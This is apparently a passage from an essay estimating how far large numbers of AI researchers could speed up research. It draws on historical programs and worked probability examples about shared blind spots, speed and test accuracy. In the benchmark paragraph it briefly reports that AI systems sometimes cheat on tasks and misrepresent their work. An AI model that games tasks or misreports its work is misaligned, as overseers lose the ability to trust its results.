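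Parallel attempts are less valuable if they share a weakness, as Atlas, Thor and Jupiter did with their engine pumps, and copies of one AI model may be even more alike. Suppose 100 copies look for a way around a problem, and each has an independent 1% chance of finding it. At least one succeeds 63% of the time. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that the answer lies in a blind spot they all share, and that otherwise each copy has an independent 2% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one succeeds falls to 43%, and adding more copies can't raise it above 50%. If the 100 copies were split evenly between two models with unrelated blind spots, at least one would succeed 53% of the time.

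Trammell writes that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. Greenblatt's 20-fold estimate assumes they already have.

Historical programs are a poor guide to the effect of faster thinking. Groves could hire more engineers and make them work longer, but he could not hire engineers who thought 50 times as fast. Speed avoids the parallel penalty, because one fast researcher can use each result before starting the next step. If output grows as the number of researchers to the power 0.4, then for work that does not have to wait for experiments, making every researcher 50 times as fast produces about ten times as much output as hiring 50 times as many.

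How much calendar time large numbers of AI researchers would save depends on the work. NASA took more than a year to choose a route to the Moon. AI researchers could have done the calculations much sooner, but perhaps could not have settled the quarrels between NASA's centers. They could have shortened the pauses between test firings of the F-1 engine, but technicians would still have had to build and fire each new injector. They could have done almost nothing to shorten the two months of safety follow-up for the COVID-19 vaccines. Chan and colleagues identify training runs as the most important wait of this kind in AI. Companies can avoid some of that wait by improving existing models, but it is unclear how much.

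AI research also often lacks a test as clear as the Trinity explosion. Developers rely heavily on benchmarks, but a method that raises a model's score may not make the model more useful. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Cunningham and colleagues think automated research may speed up progress on abilities that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, well before it does so for others.

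As ideas become easier to produce, poor tests waste more computing power. Suppose AI researchers propose 1,000 methods, of which 10 are good, and a small experiment judges each correctly 80% of the time. Eight good methods and 198 bad ones pass, so only about 4% of the methods that go on to larger experiments are good. If the small experiment is right 99% of the time, about half of them are good. A company with plenty of AI researchers might therefore save more time by having them improve its tests than by having them propose more methods.
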